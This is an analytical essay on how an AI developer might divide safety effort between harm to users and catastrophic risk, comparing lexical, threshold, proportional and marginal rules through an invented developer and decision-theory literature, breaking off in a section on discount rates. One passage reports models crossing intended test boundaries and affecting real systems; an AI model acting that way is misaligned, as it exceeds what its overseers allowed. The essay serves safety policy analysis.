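# Dividing an AI developer's safety effort between harm to its users and catastrophic risk: lexical and proportional rules

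## The decision and the rules on offer

An AI developer can try to prevent at least two kinds of harm. Its products can injure their users, as when a chatbot encourages someone to hurt themselves. Its most capable models can also raise the chance of a rare disaster, such as an engineered epidemic, that would kill a very large number of people who never used the product. Safety staff who work on one of these problems are mostly not working on the other, so the company needs a way to divide them. Under a lexical rule, it serves one aim before it gives anything to the other. Under a proportional rule, it gives each aim a share. Under a marginal rule, it considers what one more person would achieve on each problem and assigns staff accordingly.

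Public arguments on the subject often resemble a lexical rule. The philosopher Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, criticised a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday while AI poses risks today. Price asked why anyone should have to choose, though he granted that limited time and money force some choices. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that the field should include every effort to reduce harm from AI, social or catastrophic, and judge each on its merits. That seems right, but it leaves open how many people should work on each effort.

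### Safety effort and the size of the budget

Safety effort is the staff, computing power, engineering time and release delay that a developer spends on preventing harm from its systems. Delay counts because the developer earns nothing from a model while holding it back for more tests. Much of the work is testing. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe safety evaluation, in which researchers check whether a model will produce material such as hate speech or instructions for making dangerous chemicals, and red-teaming, in which testers pose as ill-intentioned users. Interpretability researchers study the model's internal computations, because good behaviour in a test may not guarantee that the model is safe. Other staff filter dangerous material out of the training data, or fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples or on ratings of its answers.

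The question here is how a developer should divide its safety effort, taking the total as given. How large the total should be is a separate question, which depends on what the company would give up for more safety, such as revenue or its position against competitors. A company with ten safety staff could divide them perfectly and still have far too few. The two questions are connected in one case. If a developer sets a standard of protection that even its whole safety staff could not meet, the total is too small for that standard, however the staff are divided.

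Some work serves both aims. A team that monitors conversations can build one system to flag both a user in crisis and a user who asks how to culture a pathogen, and much the same training methods teach a model to refuse in either case. Other work serves mainly one aim. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, drew on more than 170 clinicians to improve its model's answers to people in distress, but their knowledge is of little use against a biological weapon. The rules below concern only this second kind of work, because effort that serves both aims doesn't have to be divided between them.

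### Two classes of harm

User harm is injury that a developer's products do now to the people who use them. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15% of the users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, and Dawn's *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT* put these groups at about 1.2 million and slightly under 600,000 people. ChatGPT has since passed one billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). At the 2025 rate, about 1.5 million people a week would show signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

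These are estimates of how many people are in distress, not of how many ChatGPT harmed. Many would presumably have been in distress anyway, and the chatbot may have helped some. OpenAI also warns that such conversations are so rare that small changes in method can change the estimates a lot, and that its detection system has to tolerate false alarms to catch a useful share of real cases. The rate of bad answers is a closer measure of harm. OpenAI estimated that an update had cut the rate of substandard answers about suicide and self-harm in real conversations by 65%, but it did not give the rate itself, so readers cannot work out how many bad answers remain.

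Other evidence bears more directly on injury. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that linked at least seven suicides to long ChatGPT conversations but did not establish that the conversations caused them. Outsiders can also test the product directly. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a version for teenagers in August 2026. Clinical experts had picked out 201 prompts that called for crisis resources. ChatGPT named a crisis hotline in 33% of its answers to these prompts before the launch and 23% after it, Raj reported in *OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children*.

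Catastrophic risk is the chance of a rare event that would kill or gravely harm a very large number of people, most of them not users. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) cites an April 2026 warning from an international group of experts that biological misuse requires less expertise as frontier models get better at tasks such as pathogen design. It also discusses loss of control over highly autonomous systems, and points to cases in which models crossed the intended boundaries of a test and affected real systems.

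Governments and developers have also taken up the concern. In November 2026, after a meeting convened by the French president, several governments and seven companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, backed the text published by Government.nl as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Its supporters hold that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks of frontier models alone. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports, from the French presidency's account, that model evaluations should cover malicious use and loss of control. The presidency named no timetable or sanctions. According to *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event and The Choices*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center, developers' model reports and the risk teams at government AI institutes now treat a major AI-assisted cyber, biological or chemical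 attack as a credible concern.

A concern can be credible without having a known probability. The World Internet Conference calls the likelihood of such events uncertain. The Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* is more sceptical. It finds little evidence that AI agents act of their own accord, and calls for closer scrutiny of the assumptions and mathematics behind precise-looking estimates of catastrophe. But it accepts that governments and criminals could do terrible damage with these tools.

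The two classes of harm differ most obviously in frequency. People in crisis talk to ChatGPT every week, while an AI-caused catastrophe may never happen. The evidence differs for the same reason. A team working on user harm can compare the model's answers before and after a change, but according to the World Internet Conference, the evidence on catastrophe comes mainly from capability evaluations and expert assessments. A team working on catastrophic risk could have the same uneventful record after ten years whether its work was excellent or poor.

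The victims also differ. Users have some relationship with the company and can at least in principle stop using the product, while most victims of a catastrophe would be strangers to it and have no such choice. Nobody can undo a death of either kind, but a developer can often remove the fault that led to user harm. OpenAI, for example, retired GPT-4o, the older model that press reports associated with several of the worst cases. A developer could not withdraw a pathogen in the same way. This is why a World Internet Conference paper recommends responding rapidly to urgent but localised harms, and testing before release where the consequences would be widespread and hard to reverse.

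### An invented developer

The rules are easier to compare using a hypothetical developer with 100 safety staff, each of whom works on either user harm or catastrophic risk. Without their work, user harm would cause an expected 100 deaths a year, and there would be a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a catastrophe that kills 9 million people. These figures are illustrative.

Expected value is useful for comparing a steady loss with an unlikely one. It is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For the catastrophe, the possible outcomes are 9 million deaths and none.

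(1/10,000 × 9,000,000) + (9,999/10,000 × 0) = 900 expected deaths a year

The figure of 100 for user harm is also an expected value, and would be the same if the developer thought 80 deaths and 120 deaths equally likely. The 900 is odd because no year would have a death toll close to it. Over a forty-year career, a manager at this company would see about 4,000 users die if nobody acted, but would have only about a 0.4% chance of seeing the catastrophe. Whether an average over such unlikely outcomes should guide a decision is a serious question separate from the arithmetic.

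Price's main principle is that the more disastrous a possible failure, the more improbable it needs to be before people can safely ignore it. By expected value, the catastrophe in the example is as bad as 100 user deaths when its yearly chance is 1 in 90,000, and worse at any higher chance. But nobody knows such chances well. Price recalls that NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure for the Space Shuttle, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the risk at about 1 in 100 launches. If the developer in the example had overestimated its risk by the same factor of a thousand, its 900 expected deaths would fall below one. Price answers that imprecise and contested probabilities are normal in risk management, and that people have nothing better to work with when they have to choose.

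### The rules, applied once each

The word "lexical" refers to dictionary order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Under a strict lexical rule, the developer serves the first aim as far as possible and uses the second only to break ties. If users come first, all 100 staff work on user harm, as long as the hundredth person can still reduce it. If catastrophic risk comes first, all 100 work on that. Either result is a corner allocation, which gives one risk the whole budget. The sizes of the two harms don't affect the division, so with users first it would be the same whether the catastrophe killed nine people or nine billion.

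A threshold lexical rule is milder than the strict one, because the developer serves the first aim only until it reaches a stated level, and then turns to the second. Suppose that users come first, that the level is 40 user deaths a year, and that 20 of the developer's 100 staff are enough to reach it. The other 80 then work on catastrophic risk. The division of staff depends mostly on the level. If the developer sets it at zero deaths, and all 100 staff cannot achieve that, the threshold rule has the same result as the strict one.

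Under a proportional rule, each aim gets a share of the budget equal to its share of some measure, which the developer must choose. If the measure is expected deaths, catastrophic risk accounts for 900 of 1,000, so it gets 90 staff and user harm gets 10. The developer could instead count only deaths among its own users, or deaths in a typical year. If it is unsure about the ethics, it might use credence, the degree of belief, from 0 to 100 percent, that a person has in a claim or a moral theory. The table applies these measures to the invented developer. It assumes that one in ten of the catastrophe's victims would be a user, and that the managers have 60% credence in a moral view that favours work on user harm and 40% in one that favours work on catastrophic risk.

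| Measure | User harm | Catastrophic risk | Staff on user harm / catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths, everyone | 100 | 900 | 10 / 90 |
| Expected deaths, own users only | 100 | 90 | 53 / 47 |
| Deaths in a typical year | 100 | 0 | 100 / 0 |
| Credence in the view that favours it | 60% | 40% | 60 / 40 |

Two managers who both call themselves proportionalists could therefore disagree about how to assign nearly all the staff. The one who goes by typical years would assign them just as a strict lexical rule with users first would. The measures also differ in kind, since expected deaths are an empirical estimate that better evidence could correct, while the credences in the last row express doubt about what matters morally.

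### Average and marginal benefit

The size of a harm is a poor guide to how much of it people can prevent. If nothing the developer did could affect the chance of a catastrophe, the 90 staff in the table's first row would be wasted. The marginal rule accounts for this by dividing the budget so that the last unit spent on each risk prevents the same expected harm. Applying it requires distinguishing a team's average benefit, which is the total harm it prevents divided by its size, from its marginal benefit, which is the extra harm one more person would prevent.

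The threshold rule's division puts 20 people on user harm and 80 on catastrophic risk. The 20 prevent 60 of the 100 user deaths, an average of 3 each. Suppose the 80 lower the chance of catastrophe enough to prevent 160 of the 900 expected deaths, an average of 2 each. Suppose also that the first ten people on the user team did the most effective things, such as getting the model to refer users to a crisis line, and prevented 50 of the 60 deaths. The next ten prevented only 10, and the twentieth person prevented just half a death a year. If an eighty-first person on catastrophic risk would prevent 1.1 expected deaths, the twentieth person should move to that team, although a manager who went by the averages would move people the other way.

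Each further move gains less, because the user team gives up more valuable work and the catastrophic-risk team has less useful work left to do. With these made-up returns, moving people stops helping at about 15 on user harm and 85 on catastrophic risk, where the last person on each team prevents roughly one expected death a year. Real returns are much harder to estimate, especially for catastrophic risk, and a different estimate could change the best split a lot.

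A developer can also use marginal benefit to decide how much shared work to do before dividing the remaining effort. Suppose one more person on a common monitoring system would prevent 0.6 user deaths and 0.7 expected deaths from catastrophe. Each figure is lower than the one death a specialist would prevent, but the total is 1.3, so the developer should fill the monitoring post first. Under a strict lexical rule that puts users first, the developer would count only the 0.6 and use the 0.7 at most to break a tie.

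## Putting one class of risk first

A manager who adopts a lexical rule never has to say how many injured users would be as bad as a slightly higher chance of an epidemic. That is much of the rule's appeal, since few people want to endorse such a number. But the manager still has to decide which class of risk comes first, and under the strict version the other class will almost always get none of the safety effort.

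### The strict rule in symbols

For any division *a* of the developer's 100 staff, let C(*a*) be the yearly chance of catastrophe and U(*a*) the expected number of user deaths a year. If catastrophic risk comes first, division *a* is better than division *b* in two cases only:

- C(*a*) < C(*b*)
- C(*a*) = C(*b*) and U(*a*) < U(*b*)

A developer that puts users first swaps C and U.

Suppose that every extra person on catastrophic risk lowers the chance of catastrophe at least slightly. Two divisions with different numbers of people on that team then never tie, and the one with the larger team is always better, so all 100 people go there. The size of the improvement makes no difference. The hundredth person might lower the chance by only 1 in 9 billion, which would prevent 0.001 expected deaths a year. If the same person could prevent five user deaths by setting up referrals to a crisis line,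 the developer would still have to keep them on catastrophic risk. (These figures, like all those for the invented developer, are illustrative.)

Under a lexical rule, the second aim gets staff only when the first has no useful work left. Suppose a developer has 100 safety staff, and nobody after the seventieth could lower the chance of catastrophe. Every division with at least 70 people working on catastrophic risk would then tie, and the other 30 could work on user harm. In practice, a manager could hardly be certain that one more researcher would make no difference to catastrophic risk. Even a small chance of helping would break the tie, unless there were an equal chance of doing damage.

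The best-known lexical ordering in ethics comes from the philosopher John Rawls. *A Theory of Justice* (1971) puts equal basic liberties ahead of principles about opportunity and wealth, so a society may not trade away liberties for economic gain. Rawls recognised that a society must be able to satisfy the earlier principles fully, or the later ones would never come into play. A country can give every adult the vote and then turn to taxation, but a developer can never finish reducing the chance of a catastrophe, and with a very large number of users it probably can't finish preventing harm to them either. Rawls's model therefore supports a threshold lexical rule much better than a strict one.

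### The case for each order

The best argument for putting catastrophe first is that some disasters would end the chance to put anything right. A developer that has neglected its users for ten years can still change course, but nobody could do so after human extinction. *Modeling the precautionary principle with lexical utilities* (Bartha and DesRoches, 2021) presents a formal model that fits this argument, although its subject is severe environmental harm, such as catastrophic climate change. The model uses a harm threshold to separate catastrophic outcomes from all others, and lesser harms matter only when choosing between options that do equally well at avoiding catastrophe.

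This argument is strongest for an existential catastrophe. The invented catastrophe, which kills 9 million people, would be among the worst events in history, but humanity would survive it. Its victims suffer the same kind of harm as a user who dies, in far greater numbers. Lexical priority is more plausible where the harms differ in kind. *How to Model Lexical Priority* (Smith 2025) uses the standard example that killing one innocent person is worse than giving any number of people a mild headache. Even that claim has critics, and a user's suicide is a far more serious harm than a headache.

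The case for putting users first rests on the company's relationship with them. It built the product that injures them, it profits from their use of it, and it may owe them duties that it doesn't owe to strangers. Contractualism, the view that morality is about what people can justify to those whom their actions affect, also gives some support. A person who will be injured this year has a strong complaint against a company that could have prevented it, while each possible victim of a catastrophe faces only a small risk. *Causes and uncertainty*, Rethink Priorities' overview of its research on choosing between causes, argues that contractualism favours the surest spending on global health over work on existential risk, even if the work on existential risk has the higher expected value.

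These are good reasons to give one class extra weight, but it is harder to see how they could justify giving the other class none. A manager who strictly puts users first would accept a rise in the chance of catastrophe from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 to prevent one more user death a year. A manager who strictly puts catastrophe first would accept a million user deaths to remove a one-in-a-trillion chance of 9 million deaths.

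### Continuity and what remains without it

Economists and philosophers usually model choices under uncertainty with expected utility theory, which assigns each outcome a number called its utility and ranks options by their expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences obey a few axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility. One of the axioms is continuity. Suppose someone prefers A to B and B to C. According to the axiom, there is some probability *p*, above 0 and below 1, at which they are indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble that gives A with probability *p* and C otherwise.

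In the developer's case, let A be a year in which nobody dies, B a year in which 100 users die, and C a year in which the catastrophe kills 9 million. The manager chooses between B and a gamble that leads to C with probability *p* and to A otherwise. A manager who minimizes expected deaths is indifferent when *p* is 1 in 90,000 and takes the gamble when *p* is lower. A manager who puts catastrophe first chooses B whenever *p* is above zero, even at one in a trillion, and chooses A when *p* is zero. No value of *p* makes this manager indifferent, so the preference violates continuity.

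The standard theory cannot favor a smaller chance of catastrophe over a larger one if the catastrophe has a utility of minus infinity. Smith gives the example of a doctor who has three drugs for a fatal disease. One has a 20% chance of killing the patient, another a 1% chance, and the third a minute chance. If the patient's death has a utility of minus infinity, all three drugs come out equally bad, because infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinity. The doctor then has no reason to choose the safest. A developer would have the same problem, because every way of dividing its staff leaves some chance of catastrophe.

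Lexicographic expected utility theory solves this by giving each outcome a list of numbers. Melvin Hausner developed the approach in *Multidimensional Utilities* (1954) by dropping the continuity axiom and keeping the other main axioms. The developer would calculate an expected value for each entry in the list, compare plans on the first entry, and use the second only to break ties. With catastrophe first, a plan with 95 user deaths and a 9 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe is better than one with 40 user deaths and a 10 in 100,000 chance. Preferences remain transitive (anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C), and smaller risks of catastrophe remain better than larger ones.

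*Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice Under Uncertainty* (1991), by the economists Lawrence Blume, Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel, applies lexical ordering to probabilities rather than to utilities. Its decision-maker has a single scale of utility but a ranked list of probability distributions, and uses the later distributions only to break ties. Events that appear only in a later distribution are possible but infinitely less likely than those in the first. A manager who puts users first might want to treat catastrophe this way, but a catastrophe with a 1 in 10,000 chance is only 10,000 times less likely than a certain event.

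Lexical preferences are therefore coherent. Someone who objects to them has to object to the choices they lead to.

### When two acceptable risks add up

Many of those objections concern risk. Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, imagine a skier about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot the skier. Suppose killing an innocent person is always wrong, but killing someone who intends to murder ten others is not. If nobody knows whether the skier intends to kill them, an absolutist has to say how likely the skier's innocence must be before the ban applies.

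Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, extends the problem to every theory on which some reasons always take priority over others. He considers three answers. If the priority applies at any chance above zero, it determines nearly every decision. For example, someone who ranks great art above any amount of minor benefit would have to give all charitable money to art schools, because any student might produce a masterpiece. If the priority applies only when the outcome is certain, it almost never matters. The third answer is to apply the priority only when the probability is above some threshold.

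The trouble with a threshold is that risks add up. Suppose that the developer will not accept any action that adds more than 10 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of catastrophe, whatever its benefits. Below that limit, it weighs risks and benefits in the ordinary way. It has two new models, each of which would do a great deal of good in medicine and would add an independent risk of 7 in 100,000. The chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is:

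1 − (1 − 0.00007)² ≈ 0.00014, or 14 in 100,000

The developer may release either model, whether or not it releases the other, but it may not release both. This conflicts with a principle Huemer calls Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong.

The same thing happens with good projects. Huemer describes a donor with $20,000 and two struggling artists who need $10,000 each, both just under the threshold probability of producing a masterpiece. Considered separately, each gift is a mistake because the money would do more for the poor, but a single $20,000 gift to both artists passes the threshold and outranks any amount of help for the poor. A developer with such a threshold could change the priority of its safety work by listing two projects in its budget as one.

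### How far the replies succeed

The obvious reply is to apply the limit to everything the developer does, so that releasing one model leaves little allowable risk for the next. Huemer objects that this would make criminal justice impossible. Suppose nobody may take more than a 5% risk of punishing an innocent person, and courts convict only when the chance of innocence is 0.005%. After about a thousand convictions, the total risk passes 5%, and the courts would have to stop. If a jury must also count the risks that other juries have taken, the standard of proof rises with every trial.

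This objection is serious for courts but weaker for a single company. A developer releases only a few major models a year and the same managers approve all of them, so they can reasonably set a limit on the total risk and divide it among the releases. The objection is still serious when there are several companies. Ten developers that each stay within a limit of 10 in 100,000 could together create a risk of nearly 1 in 1,000, and a limit on the total would leave no room for a newcomer if its rivals had already used it up.

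Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch argue instead in *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty* (2008) that a moral constraint protects individuals, so the threshold should apply to the risk each person faces and not to the chance that someone is wronged. Courts can then keep convicting people, since no particular defendant faces a high risk of unjust punishment. Huemer objects to a position of this kind with the example of a soldier who can end a just war by shooting one man or by destroying one of ten cities, chosen at random. Shooting the man carries a 10.1% chance of killing an innocent person. Destroying a city certainly kills a million innocent people, but each inhabitant of the ten cities faces only a 10% risk. With a threshold just above 10%, the soldier must destroy the city.

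The reply is even less useful for catastrophic risk. The hypothetical catastrophe causes 900 expected deaths a year among more than 8 billion people, so the average person's yearly risk is about 1 in 9 million. Any ordinary threshold for individual risk would be much higher, so a developer using one could never put catastrophe first, however many people it might kill.

Lee-Stronach (2017), in *Moral priorities under risk*, argues that lexical theories can give satisfactory guidance if they borrow more from decision theory. As Smith explains, the proposal combines lists of utilities with permission to ignore very unlikely outcomes. Someone can then drive to a pharmacy for a friend's headache pills despite the minute chance of killing a pedestrian. However, the result depends on how outcomes are divided. Smith imagines a pile of 10 million pills and a person who ignores any outcome with a probability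 below 1 in 5 million. If one pill is poisoned, the person may hand over a pill from the pile. If ten are poisoned, the chance of death is 1 in a million, which is too high to ignore. Yet someone who lists the ten poisoned pills as separate outcomes can ignore them all, because each has a chance of only 1 in 10 million. Someone who also lists each harmless pill separately would have to ignore every outcome. Similarly, a developer that ignored outcomes with a probability below 1 in 100,000 could leave catastrophic risk out of its calculation by listing a hundred pathogens separately, each with a chance of 1 in a million.

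Lee-Stronach avoids discarding every outcome by comparing each one with the most likely outcome of the same action. Smith shows that redescribing the outcomes can still change which ones are discarded. He would instead ignore abnormal outcomes, meaning those that would need a special explanation. A fatal crash on a short drive by a sober driver needs one, but drawing a poisoned pill at random doesn't, however large the pile. This stops people from splitting a risk until each part is small enough to ignore. But it is hard to apply to a new technology, because nobody has a settled idea of what is normal for it, and a company with an uneventful record could call any catastrophe abnormal.

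Lazar and Lee-Stronach, in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (2017), argue that believers in absolute priorities can use orthodox expected utility theory if the total badness of the lesser harms has a limit. Suppose that *n* headaches together are as bad as 1 − 0.999999ⁿ of a death. No number of headaches is then as bad as one certain death, but about 10,000 headaches are as bad as a 1% chance of a death. The theory satisfies continuity and needs no arbitrary threshold. But for a developer that puts catastrophe first, the lesser harms include users' deaths. To limit the total badness of those deaths, the developer would have to treat each further death as less bad than the one before, which seems wrong. Barrington, in *Deontological decision theory* (2022), finds that, given modest further assumptions, nobody can consistently hold both that some amount of one good is better than any amount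 of another and that comparisons between outcomes may leave out people whom the choice doesn't affect.

These replies show that a careful lexical theory can overcome the problem of risk, at least when one harm is trivial compared with the other. Lee-Stronach's *Morality, Uncertainty* has since defended theories with absolute constraints. It separates several types of these theories and proves what is and isn't possible for them, so the objection may not apply equally to all of them. None of this gives a developer much reason to put one class of harm strictly first when both classes include deaths. Huemer's own solution is simpler. It gives the important reason a large but finite weight W, and counts a probability *p* of it as *p* × W. A manager who thinks that a death in a catastrophe is ten times as bad as a user's death can then enter 9,000 instead of 900 in the calculation, and still assign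 some staff to preventing harm to users.

### Stopping at a line

A threshold lexical rule keeps the order of priorities but gives the developer a first aim it can satisfy. Suppose catastrophe comes first and the threshold is a yearly chance of 1 in 11,250, or 800 expected deaths. If 40 staff can bring the risk below the threshold, the other 60 can work on user harm. This fixes the worst feature of the strict rule and is closer to what Rawls had in mind. Managers can also check, at least in principle, whether the risk is below the threshold, whereas nobody can check that a risk is as low as possible.

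The line creates odd priorities on either side. With 39 people on catastrophic risk, the chance is slightly too high, so the fortieth person must join that team however much they could do for users. With 40, the rule gives no weight to adding a forty-first. Yet a forty-first might prevent 1.8 expected deaths a year, while the least useful of the 60 people on user harm prevents 0.1. Moving that person to catastrophic risk would save more lives, and the number 800 is no reason not to.

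Small errors in the estimates can also change the division a lot. Suppose, as before, that 80 people could reduce expected catastrophe deaths from 900 to 740, a cut of about 18%. If the true starting risk were 10% higher, at 990 expected deaths, the same proportional cut would leave about 814. Even 80 people would then be too few to reach the line, and the number free to work on user harm would fall from 60 to fewer than 20. Nobody can come close to estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe to within 10%.

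Someone also has to choose the threshold. Developers that publish risk thresholds mostly set their own, and a company has an interest in choosing one it already meets. A regulator would have less of a conflict of interest, but would depend on the company for much of its information. Whoever chooses must also say whether the threshold covers one model, one company or the whole industry, and whether it covers a month or a decade. These decisions can matter more than the number, because almost any risk looks small over a short enough period.

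### Chasing tiny probabilities

Under a strict lexical rule that puts it first, the developer must pursue any reduction in catastrophic risk, however small. Defenders can answer that ordinary expected value has a similar implication. If there is no limit to how bad an outcome can be, a tiny chance of a bad enough outcome outweighs any certain, moderate loss. Philosophers call this fanaticism.

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show how hard it is to avoid. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. He then keeps offering new swaps, each time multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is good for 10^50,000 years but has less than one chance in 10^21 of working. Each trade seemed like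 an improvement, yet the person has given up a certain year of life for almost certain death.

Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory for ranking uncertain prospects must have at least one of these features:

- Timidity: however strictly people define a "slight" drop in probability, there is some payoff and some slight drop for which no increase in the payoff, however large, can compensate.
- Recklessness: for any certain payoff and any probability, however tiny, there is a finite payoff large enough that the tiny chance of it is better than the certainty.
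- Non-transitivity: A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

The proof follows the same steps as the devil's trades. If a theory is not timid, some larger payoff always makes up for a slight drop in probability, so a series of improvements can lead from a certain payoff to one with any probability, however small. If the theory is also transitive, the last prospect in the series is better than the first, so the theory is reckless.

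The same argument works for losses, which are closer to the developer's problem. On a negatively reckless theory, it is better to suffer a large loss for certain than to face a tiny chance of a sufficiently larger one. Expected value theory avoids this only if there is a limit to how bad an outcome can be. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that such a limit exists, since an additional year of misery doesn't seem to matter less just because many came before it.

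*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) accepts the reckless conclusion and argues that the alternatives to fanaticism are worse. It considers a donor who can spend $2,000 either on bednets that will certainly save one life from malaria or on speculative physics that has a minute chance of allowing infinitely many happy lives in the distant future. Most people would buy the bednets. Wilkinson argues that opponents of fanaticism must, at some point between certainty and near-impossibility, prefer a modest payoff to an astronomical one that is only very slightly less likely. Many of them must also let distant events affect their choices. If additional happy lives are worth less as their total grows, the value of saving people now depends on how many happy lives there were in ancient Egypt, and a donor might need archaeological evidence to choose a charity.

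One can also reject the terms of the debate. In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel responds to Beckstead and Thomas that people can set formal decision theory aside when enormous values lead it to absurd results. That may be sensible, but a manager would still need a way to decide when the values have become too large.

The comparison between lexical rules and expected value holds only partly for the developer. If only deaths among people now alive count, a catastrophe can kill at most about 8 billion. A catastrophe of that size with a yearly chance below 1 in 80 million causes fewer than 100 expected deaths a year, so a manager who went by expected deaths would give priority to preventing 100 user deaths, while one who followed the strict lexical rule never would. The two approaches become similar only if the harm from a catastrophe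 includes future generations without limit.

### Ignoring very small probabilities

The philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have proposed that people ignore outcomes that are improbable enough. The naturalist Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon had already suggested in 1777 treating chances below 1 in 10,000 as zero, because a healthy man of 56 had roughly that chance of dying within a day and didn't worry about it. Monton, in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), regards the threshold as partly personal and puts his own at about 1 in 2 quadrillion.

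One problem with the proposal is that those two numbers are so far apart. The invented catastrophe has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, which is at Buffon's threshold and far above Monton's. But its chance on any given day is about 1 in 3.65 million, so a manager who used Buffon's threshold and considered each day separately could ignore it forever, which is the same problem as in the poisoned pills example.

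Another problem arises when many people each contribute a little. In the example, 80 people together reduce the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 56,000 a year, an average of 1 in 4.5 million each. Suppose the developer could ignore any reduction smaller than 1 in a million. A manager who applied that threshold to each hire separately would never build the team, even though its combined effect is well above the threshold.

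Intuition is an unreliable guide to where the threshold should be. Wilkinson cites experiments in which jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million. In another experiment, many respondents thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. People who treat 1% as zero will probably also treat 1 in 10,000 as zero, even though the catastrophe would kill 9 million people.

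### Three kinds of risk aversion

Managers who don't want to ignore small probabilities can still depart from expected value by being averse to risk. This could favour preventing either class of harm, depending on what they want to avoid. Rethink Priorities distinguishes aversion to bad outcomes, to making no difference, and to unclear probabilities.

Someone averse to bad outcomes gives the worst possibilities more weight than their probability alone would justify. In a common model from the philosopher Lara Buchak, the decision-maker starts from the worst outcome and reduces the chance of doing better than it, for instance by squaring that chance. The chance of avoiding the invented catastrophe is 0.9999, and its square is about 0.9998. This leaves the catastrophe a weight of about 0.0002, twice its real probability, so the 80 people who prevent 160 expected deaths are now credited with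 preventing about 320.

Someone averse to making no difference applies the same adjustment to the effect of their own work. The 80 people have about a 1 in 56,000 chance of preventing 9 million deaths in a given year. If that chance is squared, their work counts as preventing about 0.003 deaths. The 20 people on user harm prevent 60 deaths almost every year, so their work counts as about 20,000 times as valuable. It seems doubtful that a company should reason this way. A manager may want to know that the year's work achieved something, but a person whom the catastrophe would kill has no reason to care whether the manager has that assurance.

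Aversion to unclear probabilities also favours work on user harm, because its results are easier to measure. This attitude is easier to defend, since it at least responds to the quality of the evidence. Rethink Priorities also doubts that expected value clearly favours work on existential risk. When its researchers counted only the next few generations, they found that plausible work on existential risk was probably no more than ten times as cost-effective as global health work.

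### How small are a developer's catastrophic risks?

The 1 in 10,000 in the example is made up, and nobody knows the real figure. But the reasons for doubting high estimates, such as the Breakthrough Journal's, do not support a figure anywhere near Monton's threshold of 1 in 2 quadrillion. Even if the example's figure is a thousand times too high, the yearly chance is 1 in 10 million, still 200 million times the threshold.

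At that probability, expected value would favour the users without anyone having to ignore a small chance. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, it is comparable to risks that engineers and insurers routinely handle. In either case, the developer's main problem is that it cannot tell which of these estimates is closer to the truth. Fanaticism becomes a practical worry when managers also count the people whom a catastrophe would prevent from being born, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom does when he argues that even a tiny reduction in existential risk is worth more than millions of present lives.

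## How the discount rate changes a catastrophe's share

If an AI catastrophe killed everyone, it would also prevent all later births. How much those missing lives add to the developer's calculation depends mainly on its discount rate, the percentage by which the weight of a future harm or benefit falls with each year of delay. At 3%, a life that begins a century from now has about 5% of the weight of a life that begins today. At 0%, both lives have the same weight.

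Shulman and Thornley report in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that American agencies use yearly discount rates between 2% and 7%. These rates suit a bridge or a vehicle standard, whose effects mostly occur within a few decades. Over centuries, the choice between 1% and 3% can matter more than anything else in the calculation, so a manager needs to know what the rate represents.

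### What the rate stands for

Economists usually calculate the discount rate with the Ramsey equation, named after Frank Ramsey. His 1928 paper *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* began the modern approach.

ρ = δ + ηg

Here ρ is the discount rate on future consumption, the goods and services people use. Pure time preference, δ, is the rate at which a benefit counts for less merely because it comes later. Consumption per person grows at rate g, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. An extra dollar does half as much good for someone twice as rich when η is 1, and a quarter as much when η is 2. If consumption per person grows by 2% a year, η is 1 and δ is 1%, the discount rate is 1% + 1 × 2% = 3%.

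The growth term, ηg, is a good reason to discount money. After a century of 2% growth, people would be about seven times as rich, and an extra $1,000 would do much less for them than for people now. But they would lose at least as much by dying as people do today, and probably more if their lives were longer and more comfortable. A manager who borrows a 3% rate from a study of public investment and applies it to deaths may be discounting those deaths mostly because of economic growth. An agency that puts a dollar value on each life can discount the dollars, but it should also raise the value it puts on a life as incomes grow, which cancels much of the discount.

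A future benefit can also count for less because it may never arrive. If humanity has a 0.1% chance of dying out each year, people due to be born in a thousand years have only about a 37% chance of existing. An expected-value calculation should count them at 37%, even on a time-insensitive valuation. This adjustment works like a discount rate, and some economists include it in δ, but it is an estimate of risk, not a judgment about whether later lives matter less.

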